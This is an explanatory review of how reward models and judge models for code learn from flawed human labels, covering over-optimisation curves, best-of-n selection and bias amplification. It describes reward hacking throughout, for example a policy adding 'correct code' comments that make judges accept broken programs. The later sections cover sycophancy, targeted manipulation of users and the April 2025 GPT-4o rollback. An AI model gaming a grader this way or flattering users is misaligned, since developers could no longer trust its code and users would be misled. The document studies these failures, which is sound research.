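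*RLTHF* (2025) tested the idea on trained policies. It trained a reward model on all the human labels, then flipped the labels that contradicted the model's predictions, which were 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR, a dataset of summaries. On both datasets, policies trained with DPO on the revised labels improved more than policies trained on the original ones. The flips must have introduced some errors, but they apparently corrected more.

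So the objection holds for at least some real data. For code, it holds only if raters' mistakes don't mostly favour one feature, and raters are right more often than wrong on each kind of comparison that matters. The reward model must also be able to recognise from the text what makes one program better than another. If it can't recognise a race condition, in which the result depends on the timing of two operations, it will learn only what else those programs have in common, however many correct labels about race conditions it gets.

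These conditions can hold for some properties of code and fail for others. For example, raters might reliably reject programs that crash on ordinary input but mostly prefer a tidy program with an unsafe database query. More data would then help a reward model judge crashes better than individual raters do, but it would also make the model reproduce their mistake about unsafe queries more closely.

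A reward model could also learn about correctness from cases that raters judge well and apply it to cases they judge badly. The HelpSteer3 results are consistent with this, since the reward model trained on science and mathematics labels picked correct code more often than the one trained on code labels. But if the training data also includes many misleading labels on the harder cases, the model can lower its loss by learning to reproduce the raters' errors on those cases, even if the language model it started from could recognize the unsafe query.

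Held-out labels from the same raters can't show whether a reward model is more accurate than they are. If chance slips flip 20% of otherwise perfect labels, a reward model that ranks every pair correctly will agree with only 80% of the held-out labels, and its apparent errors will be the raters' slips. When the raters' errors are systematic, the worse model can score higher. On pairs of plain correct programs and tidy buggy ones with d at 0.4, a reward model that always picks the buggy program agrees with 54% of the labels, and one that always picks the correct program agrees with 46%. A team choosing by held-out accuracy would keep the model that picks buggy programs. Running the programs on the input that triggers the bug would show which model is right, provided someone knows which input to try.

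## What do raters and reward models count as better code?

To predict what a reward model will learn from its raters, we need to know which features of code the raters favour, whether by mistake or from taste. Judge models may favour different features.

### What experienced programmers prefer

*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* tries to isolate taste by comparing programs that solve the same problem but differ in one of four ways. Commenting is the share of lines that are comments, and modularity is the number of functions and modules per line. Complexity is how quickly running time and memory use grow with input size. Readability combines surface features, such as line length, with existing measures of how hard code is to follow.

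The dataset has 2,944 pairs of Python programs. People wrote both programs in the complexity and readability pairs. For the other two axes, the researchers took a human-written program with few comments or no separate functions and had a language model, CodeGemma-7B, write the opposite version. The 73 annotators had computer science degrees and had passed a short test. Three of them rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 5 (strongly prefer B), with no neutral option. They were also given a note on how the programs differed, for example that A used minimal commenting. In a pilot, annotators rated about 90 pairs an hour, or one every 40 seconds, which may be long enough to express a preference but is too short to check the code.

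In a comparison of two versions of a function that generates Fibonacci numbers, one expert strongly preferred the heavily commented version, with a rating of 5, and the other two preferred the sparse one, with ratings of 1. The study measures disagreement as the average difference between any two ratings of a pair, which here is (4 + 4 + 0) / 3, or about 2.7. Over the whole dataset, the average was 1.49 for readability, 1.67 for complexity, 1.81 for modularity and 1.93 for commenting. If the annotators had chosen ratings uniformly at random from 1 to 6, the average would have been 1.94.

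On comments, one expert's rating seems to be little help in predicting another's. Either experts have firm but opposing tastes or they have no firm taste at all, and only asking the same people to rate the same pairs again would show which. Some may also have objected to these particular comments, since several in the Fibonacci example just restate the next line, such as a note that the function returns 0 if n is 1. Experts agreed most about readability, perhaps partly because the researchers chose pairs in which the more readable program was also less complex.

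When raters disagree, training a policy against a single reward model can make it follow a narrow majority's preference almost every time, even if no rater makes a mistake. Suppose 60% of raters prefer sparse comments and 40% prefer heavy ones. A Bradley–Terry reward model would score sparse comments higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. If the policy starts out equally likely to write either kind of program and the KL penalty constant is 0.1, training to the theoretical optimum raises the odds of sparse comments to about 58 to 1. The 40% who prefer heavy comments would then almost never get them.

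Even when the difference between two pieces of code was spelled out, some experts judged them on something else. One pair contrasted a slow and a fast way to find the longest sequence that two strings have in common. An expert justified a rating by the quality of the comments, and wrote that a slower algorithm is acceptable if it works and the comments are good. Labels collected to measure one property can therefore teach a reward model about another.

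Five language models also rated the same pairs. Most chose the ends of the scale far more often than the experts did. GPT-5 mini's overall spread of ratings was similar to the experts', but it often rated individual pairs differently. Its ratings were on average 1.85 points away from the experts' mean, compared with 1.25 for Qwen3-Coder-30B. These figures can't show whether a model is closer to experts than experts are to each other, because they measure distance from an average of three ratings, which tends to be smaller than the distance between two individuals.

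Models' stated preferences were also inconsistent with the code they chose. In a separate test, the researchers asked 13 models to choose between two descriptions, such as "minimal commenting" and "extensive commenting", and then between two programs that fitted them. GPT-5 mini picked the program that matched its chosen description only 25% of the time. Qwen3-8B matched 90% of the time, but only because it kept choosing the option in the same position. When the researchers swapped the two options, it never chose the same one again. A judge model's stated preferences may therefore not predict its verdicts on code.

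### When confident writing hides errors

A preference for some style does not harm correctness by itself, but style also affects whether raters notice errors. The clearest early evidence comes from prose. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of online workers to score language models' answers for overall quality and another group to mark specific errors in the same answers. The tasks were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. The researchers estimated that unjustified refusals to answer lowered the overall score most, while factual errors, and details that misrepresented the user's request, lowered it much less.

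In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either assertively or cautiously. The researchers checked 300 examples for each kind of error and compared their findings with the workers'. The workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers acknowledge that their judgements aren't a perfect standard, since they knew what they were looking for.

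Asking raters to score correctness separately doesn't fully solve this problem. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers an answer to a different prompt, which made it irrelevant but no less accurate. Workers still marked these answers as less factual and more self-contradictory, probably because a poor first impression affected their other judgements. A rater who dislikes a program's layout might mark down its correctness in the same way.

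Assertive answers also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, though good answers may just sound more assertive. These workers needed no expertise in the subject, and the models date from 2023. Programmers can check code by tracing it, which a layperson can't do with a product description, so the effect on code may be smaller. But code also comes with confident prose in its comments and surrounding explanation. Zhang and colleagues' formatting experiments suggest that presentation remained a problem for reward models after 2023.

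### Do judge models share developers' preferences?

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic judges with developers choosing code for their own use. It used about 500 choices from each of three settings. In code completion, a tool in the editor offers two completions, typically about 100 characters long, to fill a gap in a file. In code editing, the user selects some code and describes a change. In chat, the user compares two complete answers, typically about 5,500 characters long.

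The study's 13 judges were seven general language models, four models trained specifically as judges, and two reward models. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, because the order affects many models' choices. The headline result is that the best judges were only 6 to 18 percentage points above chance, but it counts only the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict in both orders. A second measure covers every pair and appears to count a changed verdict as a failure. Dividing the second score by the first gives the share of pairs on which the judge was consistent.

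| Setting | Best judge on consistent verdicts | Share of verdicts that were consistent | Best score over all pairs | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 68.1% (Claude Sonnet 4) | 82% | 60.8% (GRM-Gemma-2B) | 83.3% |
| Editing | 56.1% (Skywork Critic) | 57% | 47.0% (PairRM) | 66.7% |
| Chat | 67.4% (Atla Selene 1) | 36% | 57.6% (GPT-5 mini) | 70.0% |

The 67.4% in chat therefore covers little more than a third of the pairs, probably the easier ones. The 56.1% in editing comes from roughly 285 pairs and is the best of 13 results, so some of its six-point lead over guessing could be luck.

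The last column shows how often a majority of other developers agreed with the user's choice. Even people can't predict a user's choice perfectly, so a judge shouldn't be expected to reach 100%. But Mittal and colleagues measured this agreement on only 30 pairs per setting. The 66.7% for editing is 20 pairs out of 30, and with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 80%. The results support the claim that judges predict developers' choices poorly, but they provide little evidence of how much better other developers would do.

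They are also weak evidence about reward models. PairRM and GRM-Gemma-2B are far smaller than the other judges, at 0.4 billion and about 2 billion parameters, and many prompts were too long for them to process in full. Reward models score each answer separately or otherwise ignore the order of the answers, which gives them an advantage in the fourth column. PairRM had the highest score in editing, but it was still below the 50% expected from guessing.

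### How the study estimated what each judge values

Mittal and colleagues first compiled a list of criteria to explain the disagreements. GPT-4o described how the answers differed in a sample of pairs, and three engineers wrote down why they preferred one answer to the other in another sample. A language model merged these notes into ten criteria for each setting, such as "explicitness and clarity". GPT-5.1 then marked which answer in each pair did better on each criterion, or whether the two were equal.

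The next step was a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict a set of choices:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

P is the probability of choosing answer A. Each x is 1 if A does better on a criterion, −1 if B does, and 0 if they are equal, and each w is that criterion's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry model with the score gap split into ten parts. The researchers fitted one set of weights to the developers' choices and a separate set to each judge's choices, then compared the weights.

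In code completion, judge models gave less weight than developers did to clarity and more to whether the logic matched the expected behaviour. The gap in clarity was largest for Prometheus 2, at −0.92, which means that being the clearer answer multiplied the odds of winning by a factor only 40% as large for Prometheus 2 as for developers. One task was to count how many days in a row a stock's price had been no higher than today's. One completion wrote out the first day's answer explicitly, and the other let the general loop handle it. The user chose the explicit version, while five of the eight judges with consistent verdicts chose the other.

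In editing, most of the judges that detectably differed from developers on clarity gave it less weight, but Skywork Critic gave it more. In chat, judges gave less weight than developers to whether an answer drew on knowledge of the user's particular problem, and more weight to explanation. When GPT-5 was the judge, a better explanation multiplied an answer's odds of winning by a factor 1.4 times as large as when developers judged.

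Mittal and colleagues summarise the chat result by saying that judges prefer longer explanations and humans prefer shorter ones. However, GPT-5.1 scored the explanations for clarity and detail, not length. The gap in weights could also mean that developers like detailed explanations too, but less than the judges do. It is safer to conclude that a policy trained to score well with these judges would explain its code more than these developers wanted.

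The study reports eight criteria on which the judges as a group differ significantly from developers, and 35 cases in which a single judge does. With 13 judges and 30 criteria, there were 390 comparisons, so about 20 would look significant by chance at the 95% confidence level even if every judge shared the developers' weights. Pooling the judges reduces this problem, but they are all compared with the same estimate of what developers value, based on about 500 choices. An error in that estimate would make many judges look wrong in the same direction. GPT-5.1 also decided which answer was clearer, and the developers may have disagreed. The individual weights are therefore less certain than the finding that judges often choose differently from users.

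Liu and colleagues found a similar limit on 145 pairs of programs that their developers had judged without conflict. The best model they tested, Mistral Large 2, matched the developers on 71.7% of the pairs. The researchers noted that in some pairs both programs had real advantages, so the developers' choice was not the only reasonable one.

### Changing how code looks without changing what it does

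Preferences between programs are hard to interpret because the programs differ in many ways at once. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, avoided this by changing only the surface of a program. They collected correct and incorrect solutions to 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages and removed the comments. Six language models judged whether each solution was correct, before and after a change that didn't affect how it ran. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the Python programs correct.

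| Change | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% |
| Comment saying "correct code" | 92.2% | 49.0% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% |
| Variables renamed to 24 random letters | 87.3% | 44.6% |
| Comment implying a beginner wrote it | 79.6% | 29.0% |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 17.5% |
| One unused function added | 77.7% | 32.8% |

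The "correct code" comment raised acceptance of incorrect programs by 12 points. The effect was larger for Llama 3.1 70B, whose acceptance of incorrect Python programs rose from 16.5% to 41.9%. That model had been too strict, so the comment also raised its acceptance of correct programs from 49.0% to 83.3% and improved its overall accuracy. A developer who looked only at accuracy might have welcomed the change, but in training a policy could add the same comment to any program, including one that doesn't work.

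Adding one unused function had no consistent effect across models, but adding more made Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly lenient. With eight unused functions, it accepted 53% of incorrect Python programs, up from 36.5%. The same model also became more lenient as random variable names grew longer, starting at two letters. Moon and colleagues suggest that it may have associated long names with sophistication, and note that people would probably find such names harder to understand.

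Asking the judge to write test cases before deciding reduced some of these effects, but it also lowered the judge's accuracy on unaltered programs from about 72% to 67%. The judges date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may be less affected. Moon and colleagues did not test reward models or people, and their judges assessed one program at a time. In a pairwise comparison, much of a comment's effect might cancel out if both programs carried it.

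Liu and colleagues' experiments with comments used models trained to compare two programs. They trained these models without labels from raters. Some training pairs came from real code changes, where they assumed the later version was better. For others, a small language model wrote a program and a larger one, Llama 3 70B, criticised and improved it. The team normally removed comments from the code, but in these experiments they left them in and measured the effect.

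When models trained on code without comments were tested on code with comments, their accuracy on the correctness pairs fell from 63.0% to 59.1% for Mistral Nemo and from 59.5% to 53.3% for the smaller Mistral 7B. The changes on the security and efficiency pairs were mostly smaller. When the training data also included comments, Mistral Nemo's accuracy on correctness dropped to 52.1%, barely above guessing. Mistral 7B's accuracy on correctness stayed about the same, at 60.5%, but its accuracy on security fell from 91.8% to 79.2%.

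Liu and colleagues suggest that models are biased towards text like their own, and that comments written by language models can make faulty code look sound. They didn't test this explanation separately, which they could have done by, for example, putting accurate comments on the working program and misleading ones on the broken one. Removing comments also has a drawback when the aim is to judge readability, because the rater or model should then assess the comments too.

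### How a small lean towards length can dominate a reward model

Length is the surface feature researchers have studied most in reward models. Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way To Go*, trained reward models on three public datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to general questions. Stack contains technical questions and answers from the Stack Exchange sites and uses readers' upvotes in place of raters' choices. RLCD contains conversations and derives its preferences by asking a model for a good answer and a bad one.

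| Dataset | Longer answer preferred in the labels | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation between reward and length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

In WebGPT, the longer answer won only slightly more often than the shorter one, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry gap of about 0.23. Yet the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. This may be partly because the model learned little else, since even a weak preference for length can account for much of the variation in scores if all the other preferences are weaker.

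Singhal and colleagues found evidence for this account by tracking the models' predictions during training. The reward models made little progress on most pairs. Where they became confident, they overwhelmingly favoured the longer answer and were usually wrong when the shorter one was the preferred answer. Length is easy to detect in any text, while the reasons one answer is more accurate than another vary from pair to pair.

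A bias of this kind can look like an improvement. Singhal and colleagues trained policies with a reward based only on length, up to a target, and used language models that simulated human annotators to compare the answers with those of the original model. The length-trained policies won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, while policies trained with the full reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. When the two kinds of policy were compared directly, those trained with the full reward models did better, most clearly on Stack. Longer answers may have been more informative, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, or the simulated annotators may have shared the reward models' bias.

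Of the three datasets, Stack is the closest to programming and had the weakest correlation between reward and length. When the researchers balanced the Stack labels so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, the correlation disappeared and the reward model still chose correctly 61.9% of the time. After the same balancing, the WebGPT model was close to guessing, at 52.6%. A reward model trained on technical answers can therefore learn more than length, at least if its data doesn't make it easy to rely on length instead.

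These models and datasets are old, and none of the datasets consists of paired programs. The HelpSteer3 results from 2025 are closer to current practice. In those results, the reward model trained only on code comparisons did little better than chance when style favoured the wrong answer.

### Inherited, created in training, or a difference of taste?

A reward model that prefers heavily commented code may have learned this from its raters, developed the preference in training, or got it from the language model it was built on. The preference may also be a reasonable taste that some developers share and others don't. If the raters are the source, better instructions might correct their habit, while a fault that arises in training needs different data or a different training method. A difference of taste may need no correction, though a product could let users choose a style.

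To test whether a reward model has inherited its raters' preference for comments, researchers could take several hundred programs, make a second version of each that differs only in its comments, and show the pairs to the original raters and the reward model. If the raters choose the commented version 65% of the time, a reward model that has copied their preference should score that version about 0.62 points higher. If the gap is 2.2 points, which corresponds to a 90% preference, training has exaggerated the raters' preference. If the raters show no preference on these pairs, they may have favoured commented programs in the original data for some other reason, such as more careful code.

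Retraining on altered labels is a second test. If the preference disappears once the labels no longer favour the feature, the imbalance in the labels probably caused it. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data, the correlation with length disappeared on WebGPT and Stack, but on RLCD it only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. Something else must have sustained it there, perhaps another feature that tends to accompany length.

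The existing experiments on code fit these categories only loosely. A model's preference for random variable names is unlikely to come directly from raters, who would have trouble reading them. But raters might favour long, descriptive names, and a model could extend that preference to long names of any kind. Liu and colleagues' models became sensitive to comments without any labels from raters, so this looks like an effect of training. However, Llama 3 70B, which produced many of their training examples, may have picked up human preferences from its own training.

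A judge that accepts a broken program because of a comment has made a mistake, no matter where it learned to do so, because correctness isn't plausibly a matter of taste. For qualities such as brevity, researchers could check whether a second group of developers agrees with the model's scores, and whether the style it scores higher helps people do something measurable, such as find a bug faster.

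Even a close look doesn't always settle which program is better. One task in the expert preference study was to choose the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. The task required an efficient method called dynamic programming, and the program had to return both the total value and the items chosen. One program was fast but returned only the value. The other also returned the items, but it tried every combination, which becomes impractically slow as the number of items grows. An expert slightly preferred the fast program, while GPT-5 mini strongly preferred the slow one because its answer was complete. The researchers count this as one of the times the model lapsed into using criteria other than complexity, but each program met half of the requirements.

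Mittal and colleagues' results can't distinguish the three explanations, because the developers in their study weren't the raters whose preferences were used to train the judges. A judge could have learned its own raters' preferences perfectly and still disagree with these developers. Researchers could use the same method to distinguish the explanations by fitting its ten weights to three sets of choices: the labels used to train a reward model, the reward model's own choices, and the choices of the developers who will use the code. If the reward model's weights differ from those of its training labels, the difference arose in training. If they match the labels' weights but differ from the developers', the reward model has learned its raters' preferences accurately, but those raters want something different from the developers.

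## What happens when a model is trained hard on a flawed reward?

A reward model that slightly overrates comments does little harm until developers select or train for high scores. High-scoring programs are better than average, but they also include a disproportionate number of bad programs that the reward model overrated. The harder developers select for high scores, the more they select for these mistakes.

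### Picking the best of n programs

*Best-of-n sampling* has this effect even though the policy never changes. The policy writes n programs for the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developers keep the one with the highest score. A larger n means stronger selection.

In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, a score is true quality plus an unrelated error. If quality and error are both normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one point, the top score averages about 2.2 among ten programs and 3.5 among a hundred, and on average half of that is error. Choosing from a hundred programs instead of ten raises the chosen program's true quality from about 1.1 to 1.8, but the score makes this gain look twice as large.

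Rare, large errors can do more harm. Suppose one program in a thousand opens with a comment claiming that the code has passed every test. All of these programs are broken, but the reward model scores them above everything else. The chance that n programs include at least one of them is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 1% for n = 10, about 10% for n = 100 and 63% for n = 1,000. Developers who sample a thousand programs and keep the highest-scoring one would therefore keep a broken program most of the time. An ordinary accuracy test would barely reveal the fault, because only about one random pair in 500 contains such a program.

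To compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, researchers measure how far the chosen answers have moved from the policy's ordinary ones. For best-of-n, the KL divergence has a simple formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This gives about 1.4 for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

### The over-optimisation curves

*Over-optimisation* means continuing to train or select for a higher proxy reward past the point where true quality stops rising with it. Finding that point takes a very large number of reliable judgements, which would be expensive to collect from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by replacing the raters with a reward model.

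Researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its score, the *gold reward*, as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, always choosing the answer with the higher gold reward. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against each small model and tracked how the gold reward changed.

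The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n, this curve fitted the results:

gold reward = d(a − b·d)

Here a is the initial rate of improvement and b determines how quickly the reward model's faults reduce that rate. The researchers chose the formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results of an experiment with n up to 60,000.

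The curve peaks at d = a/(2b). With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.25, it gives:

| Answers sampled (n) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 4 | 0 |

Six samples achieve three-quarters of the possible gain. Increasing the number to 150 adds the last quarter, but going to 22,000 loses that quarter. A developer who saw only the small model's score would think that 22,000 samples were better than 150.

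For reinforcement learning, the best-fitting curve was slightly different:

gold reward = d(a − b·ln d)

The reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), so the position of the peak is very sensitive to b. With a = 1, halving b from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 20. The formula can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so the same d represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

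Larger reward models had a smaller b, so training could go further before it did harm. More data also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though not by any simple formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times in training made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

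Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the decline mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. The policy starts to write answers unlike those in the reward model's training data, and the reward model's scores are less reliable on such answers. Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the decline, because with such noise a higher score always means a higher expected gold reward, as in the example with ten and a hundred programs.

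Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality. The reinforcement learning formula fits those results too, although a quadratic curve in d fits about as well. Correcting for answer length didn't remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse. In *Lecture 9* of his course, Lambert describes the same pattern as typical of RLHF in practice, where training looks healthy because the reward keeps climbing while results on other evaluations peak and then decline.

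### What the synthetic labels leave out

These curves don't measure human error, because the gold reward model's labels were consistent, unaffected by fatigue and correct by its own standard. The experiments measure how a reward model departs from the gold model it learned from, but not how the gold model departs from true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton call this the main limitation of their work.

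With human raters, true quality could start to fall while approval is still rising, and a developer who asked the same raters when to stop training wouldn't notice. Experiments with human evaluators on the APPS programming problems and QuALITY reading questions test this possibility directly.

A more recent study uses synthetic labels to ask how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In the theoretical model of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

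√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Extra KL helps until K is about as large as ln M, apart from a constant that depends on how well labels from one prompt apply to others. After that, further optimisation adds nothing and risks doing harm. Each doubling of the data justifies only about 0.7 more KL. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √ln M by only 40%.

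Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The training prompts came from LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, and covered code, mathematics and other subjects. For the smallest reward models, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward and ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain. The evidence for the square root was stronger for the larger models. The researchers located each peak by looking at the gold reward, which developers can't do in practice.

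The pattern also held when 33.6% of the labels differed from the gold model's true preference, although the fit was a little looser. The labels followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so the errors were random. The result therefore adds to the evidence that reward models tolerate random error, but it doesn't test systematic error. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

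### When a KL penalty doesn't protect the policy

The KL penalty in RLHF is supposed to keep the policy close to answers that the reward model can score reliably. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, a policy trained with the penalty had about the same gold reward as one trained without it. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

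KL also doesn't distinguish useful changes from useless ones. Suppose the starting model handles empty lists correctly in 1% of its programs and adds the comment "tested and correct" to 1% of them. Training it to do either one every time raises KL to at least ln 100, or about 4.6. The penalty doesn't favor either change, so which one the policy learns depends on the reward model. Moon and colleagues' judges accepted more broken programs when the code included such a comment.

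For some reward models, a KL penalty cannot guarantee a good result. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the sum of true quality and an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if its probability falls more slowly than any exponential as it gets larger. They prove that for such errors, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model, but their true quality is no better than that model's.

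Suppose, for example, that the starting model writes one program in a million whose score is inflated by 10,000 points. Raising the share of these programs to one in a thousand adds about 10 points to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the starting model of only about 0.006. The other 999 programs in every thousand needn't change, so the reward can rise without the code getting any better.

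In Kwa and colleagues' model, by contrast, loosening the penalty lets true quality rise without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality. They examined two open reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, so neither seemed to let a policy gain a very large reward with little KL divergence. They also searched for strings that one of the models scored highly. The best of these were so improbable that a policy producing one of them 1% of the time would add over 13 to its KL divergence and only about 0.02 to its average reward.

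The independence condition is harder to satisfy. If raters reward tidy programs and miss the bugs in them, the reward model's largest errors will be on the programs with subtle bugs. Kwa and colleagues say that real errors are probably not independent of quality. So light tails rule out one way for a KL penalty to fail, but they don't make it safe to train hard on labels with a shared bias.

### Results on code

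Researchers have traced the over-optimisation curves mostly on general prompts, and the evidence for code is more scattered. Learned rewards can help coding models up to a point. *ACECODER* (2025) compares training on a reward model's scores with training on whether programs pass tests. In one case, training on the scores improved results on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, by 3.2 points. The test-based reward produced especially clear gains when training started from a base model with no instruction training.

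Rewards based on tests have faults of their own. With an all-or-nothing reward, a policy gets no useful signal from a hard problem if none of its programs passes every test, so developers sometimes reward the share of tests passed instead. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) finds that this doesn't reliably produce better models. The share of tests passed is a poor guide to how close a program is to being correct. A program that always returns zero might pass eight tests out of ten, while a nearly correct one with a wrong index fails them all. Partly correct programs can also push training in opposite directions and cancel out.

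*Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) also raises the possibility, but does not establish, that training on correctness alone makes a model forget some of the efficient solutions it used to produce occasionally. One would expect this from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's analysis of omitted attributes. A slow program that passes the tests gets the same reward as a fast one, so nothing in the reward preserves the fast one.

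### When the policy writes the answers that raters compare

Fitting a new reward model to fresh comparisons of the policy's answers can correct an overrated feature if the raters recognise the fault. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimate the benefit by dividing the same distance d into k rounds, each with a fresh reward model. If the new labels are right, a and b stay the same in every round, and the distances add up, the final gold reward is b·d·ln k higher than with a single round.

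Raters can only choose among the answers the policy gives them. Suppose a coding model's best programs usually rely on one company's paid library, while its programs using free alternatives tend to have bugs. Raters who always pick the working program will mostly pick the one with the paid library. None of their labels is wrong, but a reward model trained on them may learn to reward the library itself. The next policy would then use the library more often, including for tasks that don't need it.

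Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, demonstrated this effect with chat answers. The effect doesn't require the model to know that it is being trained, though the name "alignment tampering" suggests a deliberate act. The researchers taught a model based on Qwen2.5-7B to link quality with a harmless marker, the word "AI". When a prompt contained the phrase "can you", the model tended to write either a good answer that used the word or a poor answer that didn't.

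GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the model's answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst. Only the better answer contained "AI" in 41.2% of the pairs, and only the worse answer did in 0.12%. The figures were similar when people labelled answers under the same procedure, at 36.1% and 1.3%. But when two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 ranked the one without "AI" higher 79.4% of the time, so it was not favouring the word itself.

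The reward model trained on these pairs learned to favour answers containing the word "AI", scoring them higher in 76.9% of otherwise similar pairs. The researchers then optimised several models and counted how many answers contained the word.

| Experiment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning or DPO | 19% | nearly 100% |
| Best of 16 | 20% | 60% |
| Best of 16, no trigger phrase needed | 45% | 97% |
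| Best of 16, weaker link with quality | 11% | 33% |
| Ordinary Qwen3-4B, trained on the biased reward | 10% | 21% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.2-3B, trained on the biased reward | 11% | 15% |

When the researchers removed the link with quality, best-of-n no longer increased the use of the word. The models in the last two rows never had that link, so the biased reward alone can make a model use the word more, although the effect is much weaker.

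Replacing the reward model didn't solve the problem either. Four independent reward models all preferred answers without "AI" in otherwise similar pairs, yet they still selected more answers with the word as n increased. Most of this can be explained by selection for quality, which also favors whatever accompanies quality. In the experiment without a trigger phrase, 45.4% of single answers contained "AI". If those answers were always better than the rest, a perfect judge of quality would choose one from a set of four 91% of the time. The actual figure was 81.6%.

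Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-n experiment with nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Tesla and requests for more resources, and selection amplified all of them. They also mixed pairs that favoured "AI" into ordinary preference data, and amplification appeared when these pairs made up 5% of the data. This is broadly in line with Zhang and colleagues' finding that a small share of one-sided pairs can teach a reward model to favour bold text.

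Three reward models designed to resist reward hacking didn't separate use of the word "AI" from answer quality. Policies trained with two of them used the word in at most 59% and 67% of answers, but beat the original model in only 64% and 70% of comparisons. With the third, the win rate passed 90%, but every answer contained the word. Five rounds of new comparisons suppressed the bias, but quality again improved less. By then, both answers in most new pairs contained "AI", so the labels no longer favoured it.

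The experiments show that the mechanism works when researchers build the link between quality and bias into a model. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training, and none of their experiments used code. Incidental links seem likely in coding models, since good programs in their training data share many features, but most of those features are probably harmless.

### Why users' feedback differs from raters' feedback

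Feedback from a product's users is free, plentiful and about real tasks. A programmer who runs a suggested fix in a large project may learn something about the fix that a rater with ten minutes and no access to the project could not. But users usually judge one answer at a time instead of comparing two, they respond only when they feel like it, and they may give a thumbs-up long before a problem appears.

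Users also reveal more about themselves than paid raters do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, point out that a policy normally has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But a user's messages may show what that user wants to hear.

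OpenAI learned in April 2025 that feedback from users can make a model behave worse. It released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

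The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its initial statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would refine its training methods.

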